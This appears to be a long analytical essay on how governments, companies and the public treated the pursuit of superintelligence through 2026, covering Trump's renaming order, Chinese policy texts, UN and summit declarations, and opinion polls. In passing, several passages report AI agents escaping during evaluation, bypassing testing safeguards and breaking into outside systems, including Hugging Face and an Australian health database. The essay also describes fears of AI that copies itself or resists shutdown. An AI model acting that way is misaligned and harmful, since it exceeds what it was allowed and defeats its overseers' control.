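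Others have tried to keep the two terms distinct. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to go on using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond (2026) renamed the AI programme of the Foundation for American Innovation, a friendly think tank, to match the new language. But he kept "artificial intelligence" as the umbrella term for everything from chess engines to spam filters, and reserved "SI" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. That is a lower bar than exceeding the best humans at nearly everything.

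### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's tone changed during the autumn, but he still opposed strict rules. He had called the risks of AI a conspiracy. Two weeks later, hours before signing the renaming order, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch to discuss those risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The White House unveiled an accord with the industry the same day. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump called the companies' promises "morally binding", a phrase that implies an obligation but names no penalty.

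Stanciuc reported that the two pages Trump posted online carried his signature and those of six technology leaders. Among them were Amodei and Brockman, whose companies had been calling for limits. Their signatures show that Trump wanted the people who had alarmed the public to be publicly associated with him and that they were willing to be, though not necessarily that they liked the new name.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The government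 therefore seems to think that engineers and investors are not the only people who care about AI.

In early November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

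Trump comes nearest to making an excuse in his remark about guardrails, where he treats some restraint as reasonable and gives China as the reason for not going further. As with Amodei, the test is what he would do without that rival. If China were his only reason, he should welcome an agreement that bound China too, but he had told the UN that he rejected any such scheme. His administration had also been calling AI regulations "onerous" since 2025 because they slow American companies down, an objection that would apply even without China. The guardrails he had in mind were for AI in general. He has never apologised for the pursuit of superintelligence, and there is little sign that he thinks of it as a separate activity.

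His language shows that too many people were worried for him to keep calling the fears a hoax. He now promises care while opposing binding rules, as a government would if it were trying to prevent a stigma. But governments talk the same way about any product that frightens voters, including nuclear power stations and new vaccines, and in those cases voters mostly fear being hurt.

### What Chinese state texts leave out

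China responded to the American plan of July 2025 within three days. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in the city. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

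The plan describes AI as a potential public good that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Its thirteen points include computing infrastructure, shared data, common standards and help for developing countries. One point, on safety, calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. The plan does not present superintelligence as a goal or a danger. It also sets no limit on what a laboratory may build, so a company could follow every point and still pursue superintelligence.

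Chinese texts for a domestic audience are more ambitious, but they are mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" policy that aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In October the Communist Party's leadership, in proposals for the next five-year plan, called for China to "seize" the "commanding heights" of AI applications. This language is as competitive as anything in the American plan, but the goal is to put AI to use in factories, hospitals and offices.

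Official Chinese documents do sometimes mention general intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, in the same sentence, to preventing its risks. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of question. American readers who assume the first meaning will see a Chinese race to AGI in documents that may refer only to the second. Helberg's claim about such a race may be right about some Chinese companies, but the state's published plans only weakly support it.

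Chinese technical guidance is more explicit about danger. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, which lists the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The committee's revision a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Campaigners against superintelligence fear much the same thing, but the framework treats loss of control as a hazard for engineers to manage. It does not blame anyone for trying to build such a system, so it expresses caution rather than stigma.

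### Alibaba's open declaration

The Chinese company Alibaba has spoken much more openly. At its annual cloud computing conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain and only a beginning. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence, which could improve itself and surpass humans in every area.

Wu described the route in three stages. Models first learn from humanity's writing until they can reason about almost any subject. They then learn to use tools and act in the world under people's instructions. In the last stage, they gather their own data from the physical world and improve themselves without people's help. He put present systems in the second stage. He said Alibaba would spend more than the $53 billion it had already committed to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

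Wu was speaking to customers and investors, and Alibaba sells the computing power that superintelligence would require. Its shares rose sharply that day. Altman and Zuckerberg also had something to sell when they made their declarations, but Wu did not soften his by promising that Alibaba's superintelligence would be personal, humanist or especially safe.

Chinese executives have good reason to anticipate how the government will react to their speeches. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he had also founded, and in 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Wu is therefore unlikely to have announced a goal that he expected officials to find disgraceful. His speech is good evidence that the pursuit of superintelligence carried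 no official stigma in China in 2025. It is weaker evidence that the state shares the goal, since officials tolerate many corporate slogans that they would never put in a government plan.

China's industrial policy doesn't show whether the state wants superintelligence either. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI, and Beijing has spent heavily for years on chips and data centres. The same data centre can run hospital software or train a frontier model, so a government that wanted only useful AI would still build much of what it would need for superintelligence.

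### Comparing like with like

Commentators who contrast a boastful America with a cautious China often compare Trump's speeches with Chinese diplomatic texts, which are a different kind of statement. Someone who quoted only Wu for China and only the order on cybersecurity for the US would reach the opposite conclusion. The table matches speakers and audiences more closely.

| Speaker and audience | United States | China |
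|---|---|---|
| National leader, to other countries | Trump, 2026: America leads and will accept no global control | Li, 2025: AI should not belong to a few, and a new body should share it |
| Government plan, to its own country | AI Action Plan, 2025: win the race for dominance | AI Plus, 2025: spread AI through the economy |
| Security text, to officials and engineers | June 2026 order: protect government systems | Safety framework, 2024: AI might try to seize control |
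| Company head, to customers and investors | Altman and Zuckerberg, 2025: superintelligence is the goal | Wu, 2025: superintelligence is the goal |

The heads of US and Chinese AI companies sound alike. The two governments differ most when they address other countries, and less at home, where both talk about getting ahead. Trump uses the same language with diplomats as with his supporters. Chinese officials speak of shared benefit abroad but of the commanding heights of technology at home, so their foreign speeches are a poor guide to what they would say in private.

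Despite the talk of a race, the table also has no clear case of a government boasting of, or excusing, an attempt to build a machine far beyond human ability. Before September 2026, neither government's main plan for AI made superintelligence its goal, and since then the US government has used the word to cover everything. The 2024 commission did call for such an attempt, but it was only an advisory body.

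### Restraint, or a bid for influence from second place

China's framing could reflect real restraint. Chinese leaders have said repeatedly that AI must stay controllable, and officials have written about loss of control in government guidance. Chinese companies also already work under binding rules, such as the 2023 rules on public chatbots. Those rules are a mixed precedent because they serve to censor politically unwelcome answers as much as to promote safety. Still, a state that can make companies register their chatbots could also make them stop a training run.

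Alternatively, China may speak softly because it is behind. American export controls have made the best chips scarce there, and Li complained about the shortage in the same speech in Shanghai. A country short of chips has reason to say that putting AI to use matters more than having the largest models. It also has reason to offer partnership to poorer countries that resent American control of the technology, and to propose an organisation that it would host. China released its governance plan three days after Washington declared a race for dominance, which made the contrast easy for those countries to see.

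The Soviet Union once did something similar from a weaker position. In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty to prohibit making or using it. Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb, which they tested in 1949. Nobody can tell from a speech alone whether a state is denouncing a weapon sincerely or because a rival has it.

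China's proposals are milder than Gromyko's. Its 2025 plan concentrated on access, standards and a leading role for China, and did not ask for a limit on frontier training. Beijing would have asked for one if it mainly wanted to slow the United States, which a limit would hold back more than China, or if it mainly wanted to keep everyone safe, in which case it would also have accepted the limit for Alibaba. Neither China nor the United States joined the leaders of more than 20 countries who urged binding safety measures for advanced AI in September 2026. China may have objected to the wording or to the other countries involved, but joining would have given a government committed to restraint an easy chance to embarrass Trump.

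The bid for influence therefore explains more of the record, though officials may both fear losing control of AI and enjoy appearing more responsible than Washington. Whether a norm grows may depend less on officials' sincerity than on what they say. The petition that Moscow backed in 1950 helped to stigmatise the bomb, whatever Stalin thought of it, because it described using the bomb as a crime. In its texts, Beijing argues that AI should be shared and kept under control, but does not condemn building superintelligence. An order from Beijing for Alibaba to drop the last stage of Wu's roadmap would be better evidence of restraint than another plan for cooperation.

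## Summits, the UN and the red-lines campaign

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly told a company to give up superintelligence, but dozens of other governments have signed joint statements about advanced AI since 2025. If those governments are moving towards a limit on building superintelligence, they could begin to form a norm without the two leading powers. But they may be agreeing only that AI should be safe, in which case a company can sign the same statements and carry on building.

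### Control, testing and not building

Governments can ask AI developers to keep superintelligence under human control, to test it before release, or not to build it. A company that met the first two demands could still build it.

Anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control will take a promise of human control as a promise not to build it. Browne, who expects a superintelligence to resist being shut down, is close to this position. Altman and Brockman expect to keep control, so for them the same promise allows companies to build it carefully. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about human control and disagree about whether it permits superintelligence. To settle this, they would need a rule about who has to prove that a system is controllable, who judges the proof, and what happens if it fails.

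At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, accepted a weak version of such a rule. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. Companies can also easily revise such promises, as Anthropic did when it loosened its pledge in February 2026.

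Pre-release testing requirements also don't prevent models from causing harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a rule about releasing models would not have stopped them.

### Paris, the red-lines call and New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Paris summit in February 2025 had a broader agenda and put less emphasis on danger. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered access, jobs and energy as well as safety, but did not mention superintelligence. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical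 clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Campaigners then urged governments to be more specific. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio, Hinton and some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

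The signatories warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, but they did not use the word "superintelligence" or choose the red lines. The organisers offered examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding it to impersonate people. Two of the examples would restrict what companies may build, by prohibiting systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation and systems that people cannot shut down. A superintelligence that stayed under human authority would cross neither line. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published a month later, was much blunter.

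South Korea chaired a Security Council debate on AI two days after Ressa's announcement (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Kratsios said there that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, and the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts this approvingly.

In February 2026 more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration at the summit in New Delhi. This time the United States signed, as did China. The declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI and its initiatives were voluntary, so the United States did not have to give anything up. Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Altman told the summit that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but the governments did not mention superintelligence in their declaration.

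### The September call for control

The tone changed on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Norway and Finland released an appeal that other leaders had joined. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the names at launch, which came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day there were 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China did not join, and Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list at launch.

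The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They wanted AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control", and they asked companies to adopt safety protocols including "mandatory pre-deployment testing". They did not say who would make the testing mandatory or what should happen if a model failed.

The appeal did not name superintelligence either. It referred to frontier models, meaning whichever models are the most advanced at the time, so it identified no level of ability that AI should never reach. Its closest approach to a limit was a proposal to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The proposal would not require a government that crossed a threshold to stop.

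Diplomats may have had practical reasons to avoid the word. A treaty about "frontier models" can start from systems that exist, whereas negotiators could argue for years about what counts as superintelligence. Trump's use of the term for all AI gives them another reason. But he announced that usage the day after this appeal came out, and the earlier declarations had also left the word out.

### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

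Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). France convened the meeting and argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which would make it a matter for the Council. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at that year's General Assembly, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

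Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (quoted in ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026)). He said that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This condition is stricter than anything in the leaders' appeal. Like the *Statement on Superintelligence*, it would allow building once safety was established, but Altman did not say who would judge a company's evidence.

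He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He asked governments for common standards for measuring what AI can do, and for fast, secure ways to report incidents.

Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. He proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing. The only ban he suggested was on a use of AI, so it would not stop anyone from building a more capable system.

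Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, criticised the companies more harshly than any other speaker. He said of the agents that had escaped that summer, "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human." He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. He also rejected the excuse that competition forces them to continue. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He called for governments to license frontier AI. A regulator could then stop a company from building a model by refusing it a licence, but only if the company needed the licence before training the model and not just before selling it.

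Several governments agreed with the warnings. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the company heads were telling the world that it could not rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He promised that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it led the G20 in 2027.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He asked for rules and oversight rather than a halt, though his principle, taken literally, would require a halt whenever understanding fell behind. He compared the task to regulating the atom after 1945 "to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". Nuclear regulation has restricted who may have the bomb and how countries run their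 reactors, but it has not stopped countries from building either.

Kratsios again refused on behalf of the United States. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new structure of global governance. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". His reported argument was about sharing the benefits with allies, not about a worse rival, so he was hardly making an excuse. The United States had also been promoting an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. It was unveiled in June 2026 by Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who had sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

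Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned countries against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides, and he accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". As The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) points out, China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework. It disputes who should make the rules, while Washington questions the need for any. But Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on AI development, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and others can develop it further.

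Russia's deputy ambassador said that ensuring human control over AI was the way to reduce the risks. He then insisted that each state decide its own controls and that international talks proceed by consensus, which would let a single state block any agreement. Bower and Lantis describe the same tactic in the talks on weapons in space. A government can evidently endorse human control while resisting every means of enforcing it.

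France invited Altman and Amodei to brief the Security Council as experts, and Miliband cited them as authorities. Governments that regarded the pursuit of superintelligence as disgraceful would probably have kept the people leading it at a distance. Many officials avoid meeting cigarette companies, for example, and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests.

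### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and they produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Canada had noted that the declaration was still open to endorsements, which may explain the difference.

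Companies that signed the Paris Call included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions without signing.

The signatories did not mention superintelligence. In their first sentence they affirmed a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available, and so assumed that somebody should build it. The strongest new promise is that developers will install ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That would cover an escape like the one in July, which a test before release would miss.

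The commitment on testing has more loopholes. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with allowance for their "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. The Élysée's text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, as does the Dutch version, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website leaves it out. CeSIA, a French group that helped to organise the red-lines campaign, said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration contains no shared limit on risk, which was the campaign's central request.

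### Guterres and Burnham look to 2027

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

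The summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports this and adds that participants wanted shared regional pools of AI chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Many of these governments think it unjust that a few rich countries have AI and they do not. A campaign that treated building advanced AI as shameful would have to win over countries that want to build more of it.

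Guterres asked for stricter limits on weapons when he spoke to the Security Council the next day. He called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and said that only human beings should ever decide to use nuclear weapons. For frontier AI he asked for "common baselines" and compared it with aviation and medicine, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said people trust those technologies because governments held their makers to account, a comparison that implies regulating AI rather than stopping its development.

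On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had just written to him that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this was highly uncertain. Burnham was particularly worried about AI that builds its successors without people.

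Andy Burnham proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he hopes G20 members will sign at a summit in November 2027 (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). It has four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Finally, AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

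Burnham drew the line between AI that people control and AI that they don't. He did not mention superintelligence or propose that anyone refrain from building it, although a strict reading of his first principle would rule out AI that designs its successors without supervision. The compact would have far more reach than the Paris Call if the United States and China, both G20 members, signed it. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the compact. Burnham seemed aware of this, since he borrowed the word "guardrails" and credited it to Trump.

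### How far each text goes

The table shows what people asked for or promised in each case.

| Text | Humans in control | Testing before release | Not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | Implied | Yes, by the companies | If risks exceed the company's own threshold |
| Paris statement, 2025 | In general terms | No | No |
| Red-lines call, 2025 | Yes | Left to governments | Some systems, as examples |
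| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | In general terms | Voluntary at most | No |
| Leaders' appeal, September 2026 | Yes | Mandatory | No, but states meet at thresholds |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes, with shutdown mechanisms | By outsiders "where appropriate" | No |
| Guterres's framework, proposed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Yes, as the core principle | Independent checks | No |

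The only entries under "not building" come from companies and campaigners. On this point, governments have yet to ask as much of the companies as those companies promised in Seoul, at least on paper. Governments have asked for more in other respects, such as outside testing, which is harder for companies to evade than thresholds they choose themselves.

The red-lines campaign has almost certainly missed its deadline. Governments had not agreed on any enforceable red lines by early December 2026, and the dates that Guterres and Burnham proposed both fall in late 2027. Governments have also not committed to negotiating red lines later, which is stronger evidence of failure than the missed deadline, because campaigners often set dates to create urgency. Governments have adopted the campaigners' concern about losing control, but not their demand for prohibitions.

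### A first step, or a substitute

Weak agreements sometimes come just before strong ones. In May 1996 governments revised an existing agreement on land mines to tighten the rules on where armies could lay them and how long they could stay active. Campaigners who wanted a complete ban were disappointed. That October Canada invited sympathetic countries to negotiate a ban outside the usual forum, where a few states could block it, and they signed the treaty fourteen months later. Officials who had spent years discussing how to use mines responsibly already accepted that mines were a problem, and some of them concluded, partly because the revised rules were weak, that responsible use was not enough.

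Some of the recent record fits that pattern. Within two years, governments went from "inclusive and sustainable" AI to mandatory tests, shutdown during training and meetings at capability thresholds. They are also building on one another's work. The signatories of the Paris Call cited the September appeal, and Finland's minister said the Barbados summit had heeded it too, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Like Canada in 1996, the September signatories did not wait for the great powers. If tests kept showing that companies could not control their most advanced systems, these governments could easily demand that companies stop building them, because they would already have agreed that control was essential.

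The comparison with the land-mine treaty has a serious weakness. Many of the treaty's signatories had stockpiles to destroy, so the ban did some good even without the United States. Most of the countries that signed the September appeal have no laboratory close to building superintelligence, so banning it at home would not change what happens in California or Hangzhou.

A moderate agreement can also reduce the pressure for a stricter one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had contaminated milk and was the public's main grievance, and the protest movement shrank. The protesters had also opposed the arms race, but the treaty did little to stop it. Testing moved underground, where the United States carried out more tests than it had before the treaty, and nuclear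 arsenals kept improving.

Rules that made superintelligence look well supervised could have a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to sign the Paris Call because they could do everything in it and still pursue their goal. They can now answer accusations of recklessness by pointing to outside evaluators and shutdown mechanisms. That could be a deliberate way to prevent a stigma, but not necessarily. Most governments want the medical and economic benefits of AI, so they would probably prefer safety rules to a ban even without lobbying from companies.

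The evidence so far suggests that governments are moving towards rules for building advanced AI rather than a ban. Their language has become stricter, but nearly all of the stricter language concerns control and testing. The narrow agreement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions, also supports this view, because rivals can report accidents to each other without either disapproving of what the other is building.

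The next drafts should reveal more, especially about what happens when a laboratory fails an independent test. The Manchester Compact could let the laboratory keep training as long as it published the result, or it could let a regulator order the laboratory to stop, which would be a conditional ban even if the drafters didn't call it one. Either version would need outside evaluators, agreed measures of capability and a way to detect cheating. A treaty against building superintelligence would need the same things, so even governments that see testing as an alternative to a ban may be making a later ban easier to enforce.

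## What polls measure when they ask about banning superintelligence

Most governments that have issued statements on advanced AI want it tested and kept under human control, and few have asked for a ban. Most Americans seem to agree. Majorities have backed a ban on superintelligence in several polls, but when one pollster offered safety rules as an alternative to banning more powerful AI, voters preferred the rules by three to one. People can want a dangerous technology made safe without thinking less of its builders. Pollsters have almost never asked whether building superintelligence is wrong or whether the people building it deserve blame.

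### From slowing down to a permanent ban

In 2023, YouGov surveyed American voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research firm with a sister advocacy group. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In early 2025, YouGov surveyed Britons for the campaign group ControlAI. About 60 percent favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 percent wanted to require developers to prove their systems safe before release.

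The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, commissioned a more detailed American poll in 2025. The communications firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is the usual meaning of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

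*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a headline figure of 64 percent that combines two opinions. Thirty percent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34 percent would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

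The Future of Life Institute asked about a prohibition more directly in February 2026. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, who rated their agreement with a sentence taken almost word for word from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, that development "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Sixty-nine percent agreed, 45 percent strongly and 24 percent somewhat, and about a quarter were not sure.

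In September 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the proposal as a permanent ban on superintelligence combined with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Respondents were therefore judging two policies at once, and someone who wanted only the pause might well have answered yes.

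Bryson Gillette came closest to asking about the pursuit itself when it surveyed 1,000 registered voters late that month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Sixty-one percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

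Universities and news organisations have mostly asked about AI in general. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

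The table groups the main results by what people were supporting.

| Policy | Poll | How people answered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Chose one of four options | 47% |
| Regulate | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Supported or opposed independent safety standards | 86% |
| Regulate | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Rated "slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
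| Pause | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Chose one of four options | 30% |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Rated an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Ban until safe | Bryson Gillette, October 2025 | Chose one of several options | about 34% |
| Ban until safe | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Agreed or disagreed | 69% |
| Ban for ever | Bryson Gillette, October 2025 | Chose one of several options | 30% |
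| Ban for ever, plus a temporary pause | Data for Progress, September 2026 | Supported or opposed | 68% |

When people judged a policy on its own, between 64 and 86 percent supported it. When they had to choose among several, no single pause or ban got more than about 34 percent. A campaigner and a lobbyist could therefore give opposite impressions of what the public wants while both quoting accurate figures.

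### What happens when voters can choose safety rules

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three policies in pairs (*AI Toplines*, 2026). With no regulation, only users would be held responsible for illegal acts. The "guardrails" policy would require companies to build in safety measures, including ones that stop AI from evading human control. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems, until research proved it safe.

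| Choice | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% |

Support for almost exactly the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63 percent looks like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Voters answered similarly about data centres in their area. Fifty-seven percent would ban them if the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38 percent would if it came with guardrails.

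Suppose a town asks residents whether to close a swimming pool that has no lifeguard, and most vote to close it. When the town then offers to hire a lifeguard, most vote to keep the pool open. The residents were worried about drowning and had nothing against swimming or the people who built the pool.

The 21 percent probably understates opposition to superintelligence, though. AIPI's ban would have stopped any system stronger than those of June 2026, so a voter who wanted slightly better chatbots but no superintelligence had reason to choose guardrails. The guardrails also came with a promise that they would keep AI under control, which many critics doubt. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A ban on superintelligence until it is safe may be popular even though a ban on all further progress is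 not.

Even a simpler question, whether AI is moving too fast, gets very different answers.

- Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September.
- Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57 percent in March, when 15 percent chose "not sure".
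- Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported about half of voters in mid-September.

Reported worry was about 20 points lower in mid-September than in May, probably because the pollsters offered different answer options to different groups of people. A real drop of that size is less likely, given that AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer.

### Agreement, sponsors and undefined terms

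Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In the 1970s the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans if they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. They asked another group if they agreed that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57 percent did.

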